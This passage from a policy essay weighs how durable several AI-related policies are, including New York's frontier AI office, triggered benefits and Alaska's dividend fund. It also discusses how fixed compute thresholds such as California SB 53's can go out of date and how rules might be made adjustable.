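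| New York's frontier AI office | Few; outside verifiers, if the further bill passes | Yes, developers pay | Some, and much of it also serves California's law | Low; Albany could repeal it or Congress could override it |
| Benefits triggered by unemployment | Weak; people leave the group when they find work | Only with a permanent appropriation | Almost none | Moderate, if the law is permanent |
| Public wealth fund with a dividend | Every adult | Yes, once it owns assets | Little | High for the capital, low for the payments |

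Alaska shows why the last entry is split. The state constitution has protected the capital of its oil fund since 1976, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on an annual vote, regardless of the formula in the law. The first payment and the 2025 payment were both $1,000, although prices had more than tripled in between. Almost every household in the state had reason to defend the payment, but it still lost value because legislators needed the money for other things.

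Of the three, New York's office looks strongest on funding and weakest on law. Amodei's plan would add beneficiaries of a sort, since testers and evaluators would earn their living from it. Triggered benefits depend most on how Congress writes them. If the law is permanent and funded automatically, opponents would have to act to end it, which was never true of the expanded child tax credit.

### Locking in mistakes

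All of this assumes that the rules deserve to last. AI changes so fast that a law's assumptions can be wrong within a year or two, and the features that help a rule last will protect it even if it is bad. Winter and Bullock cite this risk as a reason to avoid strict rules for now.

California's computing threshold will probably become outdated. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, and the law would not cover a developer that used only that much. The legislators acknowledged in the law's text, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that further legislation may then be necessary.

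The usual remedy for outdated rules is to make them adjustable. Winter and Bullock prefer definitions that officials can update, because statutes go out of date. Existing laws differ in who can make the changes. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. New York's office can write rules itself. The European Commission can change the computing threshold for the EU's strictest rules on AI models unless Parliament or the member governments object.

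Regulators can correct honest mistakes faster when rules are adjustable, but opponents can also weaken those rules more easily. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used discretion that Congress had given it to relax the rules for mid-sized banks. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably replace the heads of most American agencies, including those who set regulatory thresholds. Reviews carry a similar risk. The EU's amendment to its AI Act fixed a vague definition of safety components and banned a new abuse, but it also postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products.

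A law could let an agency widen a rule on its own but require a vote to narrow it. This would make an excessive rule harder to undo. That drawback is small for a duty to report incidents, but it could be large for a ban on training certain models, where an expiry date with a compulsory review is easier to justify.
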